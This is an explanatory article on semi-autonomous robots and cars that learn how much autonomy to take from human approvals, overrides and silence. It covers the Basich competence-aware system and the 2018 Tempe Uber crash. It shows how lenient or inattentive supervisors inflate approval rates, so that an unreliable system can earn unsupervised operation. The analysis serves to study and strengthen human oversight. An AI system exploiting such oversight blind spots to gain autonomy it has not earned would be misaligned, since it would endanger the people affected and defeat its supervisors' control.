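# Human approval as a measure of a robot's competence

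## What a robot can learn from being approved

Many robots work under a human supervisor who can permit an action, forbid it or take over. Engineers call such machines semi-autonomous because they act alone in some situations and need a person in others. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars with a safety driver and software agents that ask before they run a command. Some designs do not fix the division of labour in advance. Instead, the machine records how people respond to it, and over time it asks less where they have usually agreed and more where they have usually objected. This record might measure how well the robot does its job, or only how much its supervisor is willing to allow.

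A delivery robot might stop at a closed door on a university campus. It can open doors that need a push but not doors that need a pull, and its sensors do not tell them apart. It asks its supervisor whether it may go ahead. The two kinds of door are an example from *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), which describes robots that learn from human responses how much to do alone.

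An *approval* is a supervisor's explicit yes to an action the robot has proposed, such as pushing a door. The robot logs the approval along with whatever it knows about the situation, such as the building and the colour of the door, and then it pushes. Because the supervisor answered before the robot touched the door, the approval can't record whether the push worked. Unless the designer has the robot log separately whether the door opened, the entry is the same whether the robot made its delivery or got stuck against a pull door.

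If the supervisor says no, the robot stays put, so nobody finds out whether the door would have opened. A mistaken refusal therefore leaves no evidence of the mistake.

At other doors the robot may start without asking, as long as a person watches. The watcher can *override* the robot by taking control or stopping it while it acts. An override also leaves the outcome unknown, because the log shows that someone stepped in before the push was finished. The timing of the log entry can also mislead. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that earlier research mostly assumed that experts step in immediately after an error. In their simulations, late interventions were less useful for training than prompt ones because they were poorer demonstrations of how to avoid the error.

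*Silence*, the absence of any human response, is the most awkward case because the designer has to decide what it means. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model when people intervene and use the model to infer information about the robot's action from the moments when they don't. This is reasonable if somebody is watching, but if the robot has asked a question and is waiting at a door, silence could mean that the supervisor has refused or is away. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) avoids the problem by assuming that every request for approval gets an answer. A robot can also avoid intervention without doing its job. In an example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a landing craft can avoid interventions by landing well or by never going near the ground. Similarly, a delivery robot can avoid overrides at doors by staying away from them.

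### Technical competence and permitted autonomy

The robot uses these entries to estimate a *feedback profile*, which is how likely each human response is in each situation. The profile predicts how a person will respond, but the operator of a delivery service presumably wants to know about the door.

*Technical competence* is the probability that the robot's action succeeds in a given situation if nobody interferes. *Permitted autonomy* is how much independence the human supervisor will allow in that situation. Designers usually divide independence into *levels of autonomy*, which are rules for how much a human takes part in an action, from full human control to no involvement. A robot that asks before opening each door has a lower level of autonomy than one that opens doors while someone watches.

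A robot can have high competence and little permission to act alone, or the reverse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable software agent may have to consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one may run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts the distinction and observes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, and so infer independence from skill. When a robot learns from approvals, people may do the opposite and infer skill from independence. The word "competence" can add to the confusion, because Basich and colleagues use it to mean the most cost-effective level of autonomy given how the supervisor responds, and they say explicitly that this describes the robot and the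 human together.

A robot can learn which doors it can open by trying them and counting its successes, and for doors that may be the right method. But if a car learned this way when to pull into the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck, its failures would be crashes. A robot may also be unable to perceive hazards that a person knows about, such as black ice on a pavement or an obstacle in dense fog, both examples from *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022). Some limits have little to do with whether the action would work. A car may be able to drive itself past a school but have to leave the driving to a human there because the law requires it, and it may have to refrain from handing control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are tentative, set while people get used to the machine and relaxed later. A robot that counted only its own successes would never discover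 these limits, but one that learns from human responses can respect them without knowing the reasons for them. Basich and colleagues regard that as an advantage, and for safety it surely is one.

A supervisor's refusal can be hard to interpret. It can mean that the action will fail, that it is illegal, or that the supervisor is in a hurry. Basich and colleagues describe a driver who takes over from a car waiting safely behind an obstruction because other vehicles have queued up behind it. This is a *false refusal*, the refusal or override of an action that would have succeeded. People also differ in what they override. In a preliminary analysis of overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car, one feature of the car's model was associated with fewer overrides of one type for the first driver (a correlation of −0.146) and more for the second (0.255).

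### The approval identity

A short calculation shows how much an approval rate owes to the supervisor. Fix one kind of situation, say blue doors in one building, and suppose that the robot asks before every attempt. Let *p* be the robot's success rate if nobody interferes, which is its technical competence. Let *t* be the chance that the supervisor approves an action that would succeed, and *f* the chance that the supervisor approves one that would fail. Then the approval rate *a* is

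*a* = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The first term is the share of requests that are good and approved, and the second is the share that are bad but approved. The latter are *false approvals*, a name that also covers failing to override an action that fails or would fail.

Epidemiologists have long used the same equation for medical tests, with the test in place of the supervisor at the door. In the version that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, *a* is the share of people who test positive, *p* is the share who have the disease, and *t* and 1 − *f* are the test's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the equation to language models that grade other models' answers.

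With a perfect supervisor, *t* is 1, *f* is 0, and the approval rate equals the success rate. Suppose six in ten blue doors are push doors, so *p* is 0.60. A supervisor who knows the building and approves only the push doors will approve 60% of the requests. The robot cannot see the reason for each answer, and the answers may look arbitrary to it, but the approval rate still matches *p*. Such a supervisor's approval is a very good measure of competence, and collecting it takes little extra work because the supervisor has to answer anyway.

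Now keep *t* at 1, so that the supervisor never blocks a good action, and let *f* vary. Here are two robots with 100 requests each:

| | Weak robot, lenient supervisor | Strong robot, strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate *p* | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Chance of approving a failure *f* | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Would succeed, approved | 60 | 95 |
| Would fail, approved | 36 | 1 |
| Would fail, refused | 4 | 4 |
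| Approval rate *a* | 96% | 96% |

Each robot receives 96 approvals and four refusals. Of the approved actions, 36 of the weak robot's fail, compared with one of the strong robot's. If the robots learn only from the approvals and refusals, they learn the same thing and have the same grounds for asking to work without supervision.

If the supervisor approves every good request (*t* = 1), an approval rate of 96% is compatible with any success rate *p* from 0 to 0.96, depending on *f*, the share of bad requests the supervisor approves. If *t* is unknown too, even a flawless robot fits, with a supervisor who turns down one good request in 25. Approvals alone therefore do not determine *p*, but someone who also knew *t* and *f*, for instance from checking the supervisor on test cases with known results, could solve for it.

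A perfect record also can't show whether the robot is competent. With *t* at 1, an approval rate of 100% means either that the robot never fails or that the supervisor never objects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a language model that checks the work of software agents. When the checker reports no defects, its user cannot bound the true defect rate without independent data from humans.

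The identity can also be written as *a* = *f* + *p*·(*t* − *f*). The success rate *p* is multiplied by *t* − *f*, so this difference determines how much the approval rate changes with competence. Under the lenient supervisor, the difference is 0.10, and improving the weak robot's success rate from 0.60 to 0.95 would raise its approval rate only from 96% to 99.5%. Under the strict supervisor, the difference is 0.80, and the same improvement would raise the approval rate from 68% to 96%. When *t* equals *f*, the supervisor is as likely to approve a failure as a success, so every robot gets the same approval rate. As Edwards and colleagues point out for medical tests, the observed rate then provides no information about the true one.

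### Random and directional error

A longer record of approvals reduces only one of the two kinds of error in a robot's estimate of its success rate. *Random error* comes from chance in a small sample, and more data averages it out. If the underlying approval rate is 96%, the measured rate has a standard error of about two percentage points over 100 requests and about 0.2 over 10,000. *Directional error* is the difference between the underlying approval rate and the success rate, and more data does not reduce it. For the weak robot, it is 36 percentage points after 100 requests and still 36 after a million, so the extra data only makes the robot more certain of a wrong estimate.

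Subtracting *p* from both sides of the identity gives the size and sign of the directional error:

*a* − *p* = (1 − *p*)·*f* − *p*·(1 − *t*)

A robot's approval rate minus its true success rate equals the share of false approvals minus the share of false refusals. Which share is larger depends on the robot as well as the supervisor. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its score overstates the true accuracy when that accuracy is below 0.75 and understates it when it is above. A supervisor with the same error rates would likewise overrate a poor robot and underrate a good one.

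False approvals and false refusals can also cancel out in an overall approval rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an automatic judge makes 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but together these errors shift the measured rate by only 0.040. That is fine for someone who needs only the rate, but less so for a robot that acts on each judgment, because a false approval means a failed action, a false refusal means a needless wait, and neither makes up for the other.

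Mistakes that feel random to the person making them need not be random error in this sense. Suppose a supervisor judges every door correctly but presses the wrong button one time in ten. Then *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.10, and a robot that succeeds 95% of the time settles at an approval rate of 86%. The approval rate stays nine points below the success rate, even though the slips are equally likely for either answer, because a robot that mostly succeeds gives the supervisor far more chances to reject a success by mistake than to approve a failure.

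With human supervisors, the more worrying errors are those that raise *f*. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or says instead of checking it oneself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the system. *Rubber-stamping* is approving requests without examining them. It makes *t* and *f* equal, and in the extreme case, which Lee and colleagues give for their automatic judges, everything passes and the score is 100% whatever the true accuracy. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the history of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. It matters most for overrides. Late in a shift, a supervisor may miss a failure they would have stopped in the first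 ten minutes, so *f* rises over the day and the robot appears to improve in a log that counts silence as approval, even though it hasn't changed.

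## The competence-aware system and what its proof guarantees

The *competence-aware system*, which Basich and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a planning model for robots that can work at several levels of autonomy. It defines the use of such a log precisely enough to support a mathematical proof. They later published a longer version of the paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a robot ends up operating at its own level of competence in every situation. How reassuring this result is depends on how they define competence.

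### Levels, signals and permission

In the running example of the journal version, a self-driving car finds a parked truck blocking its lane. To pass, it has to drive in the oncoming lane, and from behind the truck it cannot see whether anything is coming. The car can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or go. Along with each action it chooses one of four levels of autonomy, which determine what the person in the car has to do and which responses the car can record:

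| Level of autonomy | What the human does | Possible responses | Cost to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drives | None | 10 |
| Verified autonomy | Answers before the car acts | Approval or refusal | 2 |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take over | Override or silence | 1 |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | Silence | 0 |

In a simulation of the car driving around Amherst, Massachusetts, a refusal adds 3 to the cost and an override adds 10. The general model also allows overrides during unsupervised driving, but this simulation sets their probability to zero.

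The car combines three models to plan a trip. The *domain model* contains the possible situations, the chance that each action leads from one to another, and the cost of each action. The *autonomy model* lists the levels and records where the car may currently use each one. The *feedback model* contains the feedback profile and a forecast of what the human does after taking over. Designers write the domain model in advance, while the car learns the feedback profile on the road by treating each response as a label for the situation, action and level that led to it.

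When the car acts under supervision, the planner uses all this to calculate the probability of arriving in a new situation *s′*:

*P*(*s′*) = *λ*(silence)·*T*(*s′*) + *λ*(override)·*τ*(*s′*)

Here *λ* is the feedback profile, *T* is the domain model's forecast for the car acting alone, and *τ* is the forecast for the human driving. If the human stays silent, the car therefore carries on, and the outcome is whatever the domain model predicts. Under verified autonomy, the car does the same if the human approves and stays where it was if the human refuses. The human's responses change *λ* and takeovers change *τ*, but the results of the car's own actions do not change *T*. Basich and colleagues assume that the car starts with a fully specified model of its surroundings and has to learn only its competence.

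At first the car is allowed to use only some of the levels. In the Amherst simulation, it can drive unsupervised on clear roads but not at intersections or past obstructions. It must get permission before trying a new level, a procedure called *gated exploration*, and it can ask only for a level next to one it already has. The car adds the new level to its list for that situation and action only if the human agrees. For example, a car may learn that its supervisor hardly ever overrides it when it overtakes on clear days in light traffic. It then calculates that unsupervised overtaking would be the best option in those conditions and asks to do it.

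The proof guarantees that a car that starts within the levels its supervisor would allow will never leave them, because it adds a level only when the supervisor agrees. This property, called *level-safety*, is safety as the supervisor sees it. The allowable levels represent the supervisor's belief about what the car can do, and they include every level that the supervisor has any chance of permitting. A supervisor who overrates the car can therefore grant a dangerous level without violating level-safety.

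### Competence as the cheapest level

For action *a* in situation *s*, the formula for *competence*, the most cost-effective level of autonomy, is

*χ*(*s*, *a*) = argmin over levels *l* of *q*\*(*s*, *a*, *l*; *λ*_H)

In this formula, *λ*_H is the human's true feedback distribution, which the car's feedback profile only estimates. The quantity *q*\* is the expected cost of finishing the trip if the car performs *a* at level *l* and then plans as well as it can. This cost includes both the human's effort and the car's costs.

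The most efficient level is usually the highest one the human allows, but someone who distrusts the car at a high level may step in so often that a lower level is more efficient overall.

Because this competence belongs to the car and the human together, the paper concludes that the system is only as competent as the human believes it to be. In its example, a human who understands the car poorly gives it a lower competence than a well-informed person would. By the same definition, a human who misunderstands the car can also give it a higher one.

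### What the theorem establishes

A system is *level-optimal* if it performs every action at its competence. The main theorem states that a competence-aware system that follows gated exploration converges to level-optimality as responses accumulate. It requires the human's responses to be *stationary*, meaning that each is drawn independently from a distribution that stays fixed for that situation, action and level. The paper also assumes throughout that the human is *consistent*, giving the same response in the same circumstances with at least some minimum probability. Every combination of situation and action must keep occurring. Finally, there must be a path from the initial levels to the competence through levels that the human would allow.

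The proof starts from the law of large numbers. With enough draws from a fixed distribution, the feedback profile approaches the human's true response rates. More responses then no longer change which level has the lowest cost, so the car stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level it has permission for. By then, exploration will have reached the car's competence, because a path to it exists and each step on it has some chance of happening. The level with the lowest cost under the learned profile is now also the one with the lowest cost under the true profile, which is the definition of competence.

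No step in this argument depends on whether an action worked. Take a supervisor who approves every request, never overrides the car and grants every new level. These responses are stationary and perfectly consistent, so they satisfy the theorem's conditions on the human, and the car converges to whatever is optimal with a supervisor who never objects. The paper defines consistency by comparing responses with a "ground truth feedback function", but this function is only a fixed rule that assigns a response to each situation and action, and always approving is one such rule.

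*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* notes that convergence "says nothing about the quality of the CAS's competence" (CAS stands for competence-aware system). The concern is that the robot may lack the information it needs to make sense of the human's answers. If it can't tell light doors from heavy ones, it may see approvals and refusals in equal numbers and settle on a low level of autonomy. The human's mistakes can also distort the result in either direction.

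The authors also concede that stationary responses imply a human who knows the robot well from the start, which may be unrealistic. They expect people to settle into a fixed pattern after watching the robot for a while, provided its abilities stay the same. In the limit, the early errors then stop mattering. This argument covers supervisors who correct their initial mistakes, but not those who settle into a mistaken pattern. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) later described the human in the original model as a "stationary black box oracle" and proposed a version with several operators whose condition can change.

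The symbol *ε* has opposite meanings in the 2020 papers and the journal version. In the 2020 papers it stands for noise, so a consistent human gives the same response with probability at least 1 − *ε*. The journal version uses it for the consistency itself, which makes that probability at least *ε*. A supervisor with *ε* = 0.9 is therefore fairly reliable under the journal's definition but close to useless under the earlier one.

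### The Amherst simulation

The model was tested on a simulated car making 100 trips between random points on a map of Amherst. Software played the supervisor, following fixed rules about when to object. The experiment was run with four supervisors. Three had constant consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The fourth started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 per trip, to represent someone getting to know the car.

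With all four supervisors, the car reached full level-optimality in every situation it could get into. The supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 had to give roughly twice as many responses as the others before this happened. On one fixed route, with a supervisor at 0.9, fewer than 40 responses brought the average cost well below that of a car that always drove under supervision and learned nothing. The system is meant to avoid bothering people unnecessarily, and the learning car did need fewer responses as time went on, while the other car kept needing them at the same rate.

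These results concern random error, though. When a simulated supervisor departed from its rules, it picked a response at random from those possible at that level. Verified and supervised autonomy each have two responses, so half of these random picks matched the rule anyway. The supervisor with a consistency of 0.8 was therefore wrong one time in ten. The one that began at 0.6 was wrong one time in five on the first trip and never from the fifth trip on, which probably explains why it did about as well as the supervisors at 0.9 and 1.0. None of the four had a blind spot, such as a kind of intersection where it regularly failed to notice danger. The experiment shows that the car can learn a supervisor's rules despite moderate random error, but it doesn't test what happens when the rules are wrong.

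The score could not have revealed whether the supervisor's rules were wrong, because competence is calculated from the supervisor's responses. In the simulation, the correct level is no autonomy wherever the supervisor's rules call for an objection and unsupervised autonomy everywhere else, so a car gets a full score by learning where this supervisor objects.

The simulation also determines how often each manoeuvre succeeds, and the supervisor's approval differs from this in both directions. The supervisor overrides some left turns at intersections, for instance when something blocks the view and a pedestrian is present, but every turn at an intersection succeeds in the simulation, so these overrides are false refusals. On the roads, an attempt to pass an obstruction succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the number of lanes, and the supervisor objects only on single-lane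 roads. On wider roads, the car is eventually allowed to overtake unsupervised even though the manoeuvre fails at least one time in five.

The car would have scored 100% whether or not the two rules were sensible. Both rules are defensible, though. A sensible person would worry about a blind left turn near a pedestrian, a risk the simulation leaves out. And because the simulation includes no crashes, a failed overtaking attempt seems to mean only that the car has to try again.

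After 100 trips the car had also changed its routes. It tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university campus, which have many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads. It avoided these areas because it would need a lot of human help there. Avoiding their intersections didn't make it safer, since its turns succeed everywhere.

In a second simulation, of the parked truck, the supervisor's rules match the danger much better. Crashes are possible and heavily penalized, and the supervisor overrides the car if it pulls out without a view of the oncoming lane or drives towards traffic that has not given way. The simulation leaves out verified autonomy because decisions take seconds, and asking before each one could be impractical or even dangerous. The car needed just over 100 overrides to become level-optimal in the situations it could reach.

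### A supervisor who misses failures

When a supervisor lets failures through, the expected human-related cost falls. In the Amherst simulation, watching the car has a human-related cost of 1 per attempt, and each override adds 10. Suppose the car performs an action under supervision and the action fails 20% of the time. A vigilant supervisor overrides every failure and nothing else, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 3.0. An inattentive supervisor overrides only one failure in ten, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2.

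| Per 100 attempts | Vigilant supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail or would fail | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides | 20 | 2 |
| Failures that nobody stops | 0 | 18 |
| Expected human-related cost per attempt | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The car is equally unreliable in both columns, but with the inattentive supervisor it seems to hardly ever need help. In the paper's overtaking example, a record like this leads the car to request unsupervised operation, and the request would look safe here too.

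In the simulations, a rule replaced the human's answer to these requests. The car could add the unsupervised level if the predicted chance of an override was below 15%, or below 5% in the simulation with the truck. Both thresholds keep the car supervised when the supervisor is vigilant (20%) but let it add the unsupervised level when the supervisor is inattentive (2%). Under the 15% rule, a supervisor has to catch at least three-quarters of these failures to keep the car under supervision.

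The car asks the same person whose silence produced the low override rate, and someone who didn't notice the failures has little reason to say no. A real supervisor could still refuse for other reasons, such as having heard about failures from someone else. If the supervisor says yes, 20 attempts in 100 fail with nobody there to step in. In the Amherst simulation, the car would also receive no more overrides for that action, so nothing would correct its feedback profile.

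### The defence of the definition

This example counts only the human-related costs, but the planner also includes the cost of failures when it compares levels, using a domain model that separately predicts the outcomes of the car's actions. Suppose the domain model correctly puts the chance of failure at 20%, and a failure costs 100. Acting unsupervised then has an expected cost of 20. Acting under the inattentive supervisor has an expected cost of 20.8, with 1.2 for human involvement and 19.6 for failures, because the planner's equation applies the 20% failure rate to the 98% of attempts without an override. (The true figure for failures is 18, because this supervisor overrides only attempts that would have failed, but the equation treats overrides and failures as independent.) Letting the human drive costs 10, so the car hands over control and the supervisor's inattention does no harm.

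If the designers overlooked the hazard, the domain model treats the action as always succeeding. Acting unsupervised then appears to have a cost of 0, compared with 1.2 under supervision and 10 for handing over. The car will favor driving unsupervised, so few of the overrides that might have exposed the mistake will occur. In this design, therefore, whether false approvals cause harm depends largely on whether the domain model already includes the failure.

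Basich and colleagues address this with two assumptions, which they make when they extend the system to learn which features of a situation matter to the human. The first is that the domain model is sufficiently correct wherever the human allows the car to act alone. The second is that the human understands the car well enough to stop any action it can't perform. In terms of the approval identity, they assume that *f* is zero. They argue that, given both assumptions, the robot never needs to revise its domain model from experience.

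Either assumption, if it held, would prevent the harm in the example. A correct domain model makes the car hand over, and a supervisor who catches every failure keeps the override rate at 20%. But it seems quite possible for both to fail at once, since a hazard the designers didn't think of may also be one the supervisor isn't watching for.

Basich and colleagues defend the assumption about the human by arguing that training before deployment, standard criteria for feedback and expert knowledge of the system can all improve a supervisor's judgment. They regard detecting failures as a separate field of research. If the assumptions don't hold, they suggest using their method to find the missing features and then correcting the domain model directly, for example with a software update. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* acknowledges that supervisors may not know the robot's abilities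 well enough in practice, and proposes a new signal with which a person could say so. The robot would then gather more information before acting. Basich's doctoral dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), relaxes several assumptions of the original model to cover missing features, multiple operators, and feedback that people give in anticipation of what the robot will do next. Its abstract does not list the assumption that supervisors stop failing actions among those it relaxes.

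One stated reason for defining competence through permission is to avoid an arbitrary performance threshold. A designer who judged robots by success rate alone would have to choose a cut-off, and 95% might be good enough for opening doors but far too low for pulling into oncoming traffic. The planner compares costs instead, so it can treat the two tasks differently without a separate cut-off for each.

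This is a real advantage, but the designers still have to decide to penalize an override ten times as heavily as watching. The simulations also relied on the 15% and 5% rules, though only as stand-ins for a person's decision. The argument doesn't justify leaving success rates out of the record, since an operator can look at how often an action works without deciding what rate is good enough.

### A supervisor who is too cautious

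A nervous supervisor can make a capable car look incompetent. If an action never fails but the supervisor overrides it 30% of the time, the human-related cost is 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the car that fails one time in five under a vigilant supervisor. If the override rate rises above 90%, supervised driving costs more than 10. If the supervisor also refuses to let the car drive unsupervised, the lowest-cost arrangement is then for the human to drive from the start.

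The journal version includes a simulated supervisor of this kind, called "Cautious", who doesn't let the car do anything on snowy nights. Weather doesn't affect the car in the simulation, so it drives as well on a snowy night as on a sunny afternoon. Its competence on snowy nights is still "no autonomy". Another simulated person, "Rushed", overrides the car for waiting behind the truck.

These supervisors test the paper's method for finding features missing from the car's model. When the car can't predict a person's responses in some situation, the method searches the car's sensor data for whatever best explains them and adds it to the model. In the Amherst simulation, the car picked out only features that the supervisors actually used, and it reached full level-optimality in the situations it visited. In the simulation with the truck, the car without the method learned to leave the driving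 to the human in many situations, including some where the supervisor would have let it proceed. The method therefore removes much of the car's needless caution, but not the supervisor's own caution. The car still hands over control on snowy nights, and now correctly predicts that it has to.

When the supervisor's rule matches the robot's abilities, the robot can use the same method to learn its limits from refusals, without having to get stuck. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) reports a small test with a physical robot that could open push doors but not pull doors, under a supervisor who approved only push doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. Once it had added the type of door to its model, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it had not yet worked out whether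 the type mattered or only that one door was off limits. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors.

### Overrides by two real drivers

The supervisors in the driving simulations were all software, but the journal version has data from two human safety drivers in a prototype car. For these drivers, an override was any time they braked or accelerated while the car was driving itself under supervision. A table gives each driver's correlations between three types of override and 11 features in the car's model.

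For some features, the correlations with overrides were very similar for both drivers. One feature, for instance, has a correlation of −0.379 with the first type of override for the first driver and −0.372 for the second. Other correlations differed a lot. The strongest in the table, between another feature and the third type of override, is −0.549 for the second driver and −0.168 for the first.

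The article's text reports that every correlation is 0.4 or less in magnitude, but its table includes two larger ones, −0.410 and −0.549, both for the second driver. The first driver's largest is −0.399. The discrepancy does little to weaken the conclusion that the model lacked features the drivers were responding to, since even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override.

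The table doesn't name the features or show whether each override was necessary. A competence-aware system would learn a different feedback profile from each driver, and its competence could differ between drivers even though it drove the same way.

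## The Tempe crash and supervisors who stop watching

A lapse like that of the hypothetical supervisor in the cost example contributed to the first recorded death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself around a fixed test route. Its operator, alone behind the wheel, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. This arrangement corresponds to supervised autonomy in the competence-aware system.

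The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, its cameras and the operator's phone records. It published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | The car's automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
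| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
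| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg well before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions every time it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

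Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard, so whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It gave no warning when that second began. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, and its own system avoided the collision in 17.

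The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash, but this operator had about one second. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to the streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show for the whole drive.

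### The board's explanation

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It called this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". *Automation complacency* means watching an automated system less closely than one should, usually because it seldom fails. The investigators found no evidence that she was tired. She had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and had a chance to sleep for seven hours the night before.

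It is an inference that the operator had become complacent. Uber prohibited operators from using their phones, and nobody can tell from the video whether months of uneventful driving led her to break the rule or whether she would have broken it anyway. She wasn't the only operator to break it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had violated the policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

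These 18 cases came from very little checking. Every test car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had the same difficulty with its operators that a robot has with a silent supervisor, because a lack of complaints meant little when Uber rarely checked.

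Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road from the driver's seat and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet on the dashboard in place of the laptop. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people. The NTSB considered the second person a safeguard, both as someone who might spot a hazard and as a reminder to the driver to pay attention. After the change, the driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

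### What a learner would have recorded

Suppose a competence-aware system had been learning from this operator. The test route was a loop, and she was on her second lap when the crash happened. On the first lap, about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of North Mill Avenue. The car got through safely, and the system would have logged no intervention under supervised autonomy, just as it would have for an operator who had watched the whole section and seen no reason to step in.

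That silence was not a false approval, since nothing went wrong, but it didn't show what the operator would have done if something had. She was looking down for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car spent moving on public roads that night. A learning algorithm that treats silence as approval, as some do, would have given those minutes the same weight as the rest.

She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If she had never intervened at this spot, those 73 trips would show with 95% confidence that the override rate there was below about 4%. Under the 5% rule from the parked-truck simulation, the car could have requested permission to drive this section of road unsupervised.

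Counting successful trips instead of the times a supervisor didn't intervene would not have exposed the danger quickly either. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's records for all its test sites list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A failure that occurs only when a pedestrian crosses mid-block in front of the car at night may not appear in thousands of trips. Deliberately testing that situation would have made the failure much easier to find.

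A log that records only whether a person took control would misrepresent the crash. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated system, so the log would show an override, as though she had caught the failure. She had failed to override in time, which makes the crash a false approval. Uber's tablet collected somewhat more, displaying two icons for ten seconds after a takeover. One was for potentially hazardous situations and the other for takeovers without a hazard, usually because the car had behaved oddly. These labels would help a learner separate necessary overrides from unnecessary ones, but they contain nothing about the times when the operator did not take over.

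Basich and colleagues rely on two safeguards, the car's model and the human supervisor, and in Tempe both failed at once. The car's software did not anticipate people crossing mid-block, and the operator wasn't looking. Uber knew about the hazard, since its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers. The company relied on operators to make up for a gap in the software but seldom checked whether they were watching.

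### Watching for rare events

Psychologists had been studying such lapses since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals late in their watches. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step each second, for two hours. The pointer took a double step twelve times each half hour, and participants had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later half hour.

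Most of the vigilance decrement, the decline in how many signals people catch over time, set in early in Mackworth's experiment. An operator on a two-hour drive could therefore be past the steepest part of the decline before the first break. But Mackworth's participants were trying to watch, and they still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end. The decrement can explain why an operator who is looking at the road misses something, but not why an operator spends a third of a drive looking at a phone.

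An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh comes closer. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), volunteers flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

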